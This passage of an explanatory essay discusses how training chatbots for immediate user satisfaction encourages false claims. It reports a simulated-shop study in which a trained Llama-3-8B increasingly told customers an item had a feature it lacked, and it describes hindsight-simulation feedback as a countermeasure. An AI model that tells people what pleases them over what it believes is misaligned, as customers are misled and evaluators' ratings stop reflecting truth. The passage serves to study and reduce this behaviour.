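*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from a simulated shop. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the chatbot, Llama-3-8B, knew about the cheapest item. Training the chatbot for immediate user satisfaction raised the share of replies claiming that the item had the feature. This share rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the chatbot knew that the item lacked the feature, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information either way.

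The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs had changed much less than its claims, which suggests that training had mainly weakened the connection between what the model told customers and its estimate of the truth. A language model classified the claims, and the trained model is small by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change.

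A customer who buys the product will soon discover whether it has the feature. *RLHS* (2025), short for "Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation", proposes collecting the judgement after that point, or after a simulation of it. In the simulated version, a program shows the evaluator what would probably happen if the customer followed the advice, before the evaluator rates it. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this led to more useful advice than immediate feedback did, while satisfaction remained high.

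The method should help most when a false claim has a clear and early consequence, as in a shop. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages. The effects of years of flattery would also be hard to simulate, and any error in the simulation would be another fault that training could exploit.

Real delayed feedback avoids that last problem but is harder to use. Han and colleagues found that long-term outcomes, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict from a reply than hearts are. Many things besides the chatbot's reply affect whether someone is still a user next month. The parcel company has an easier task because it could send its survey on Friday, when customers know whether the parcel came on Thursday as promised. A false promise would then no longer earn a 5, though the company would probably get fewer answers, and some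 customers would blame the chatbot for the courier's mistakes.
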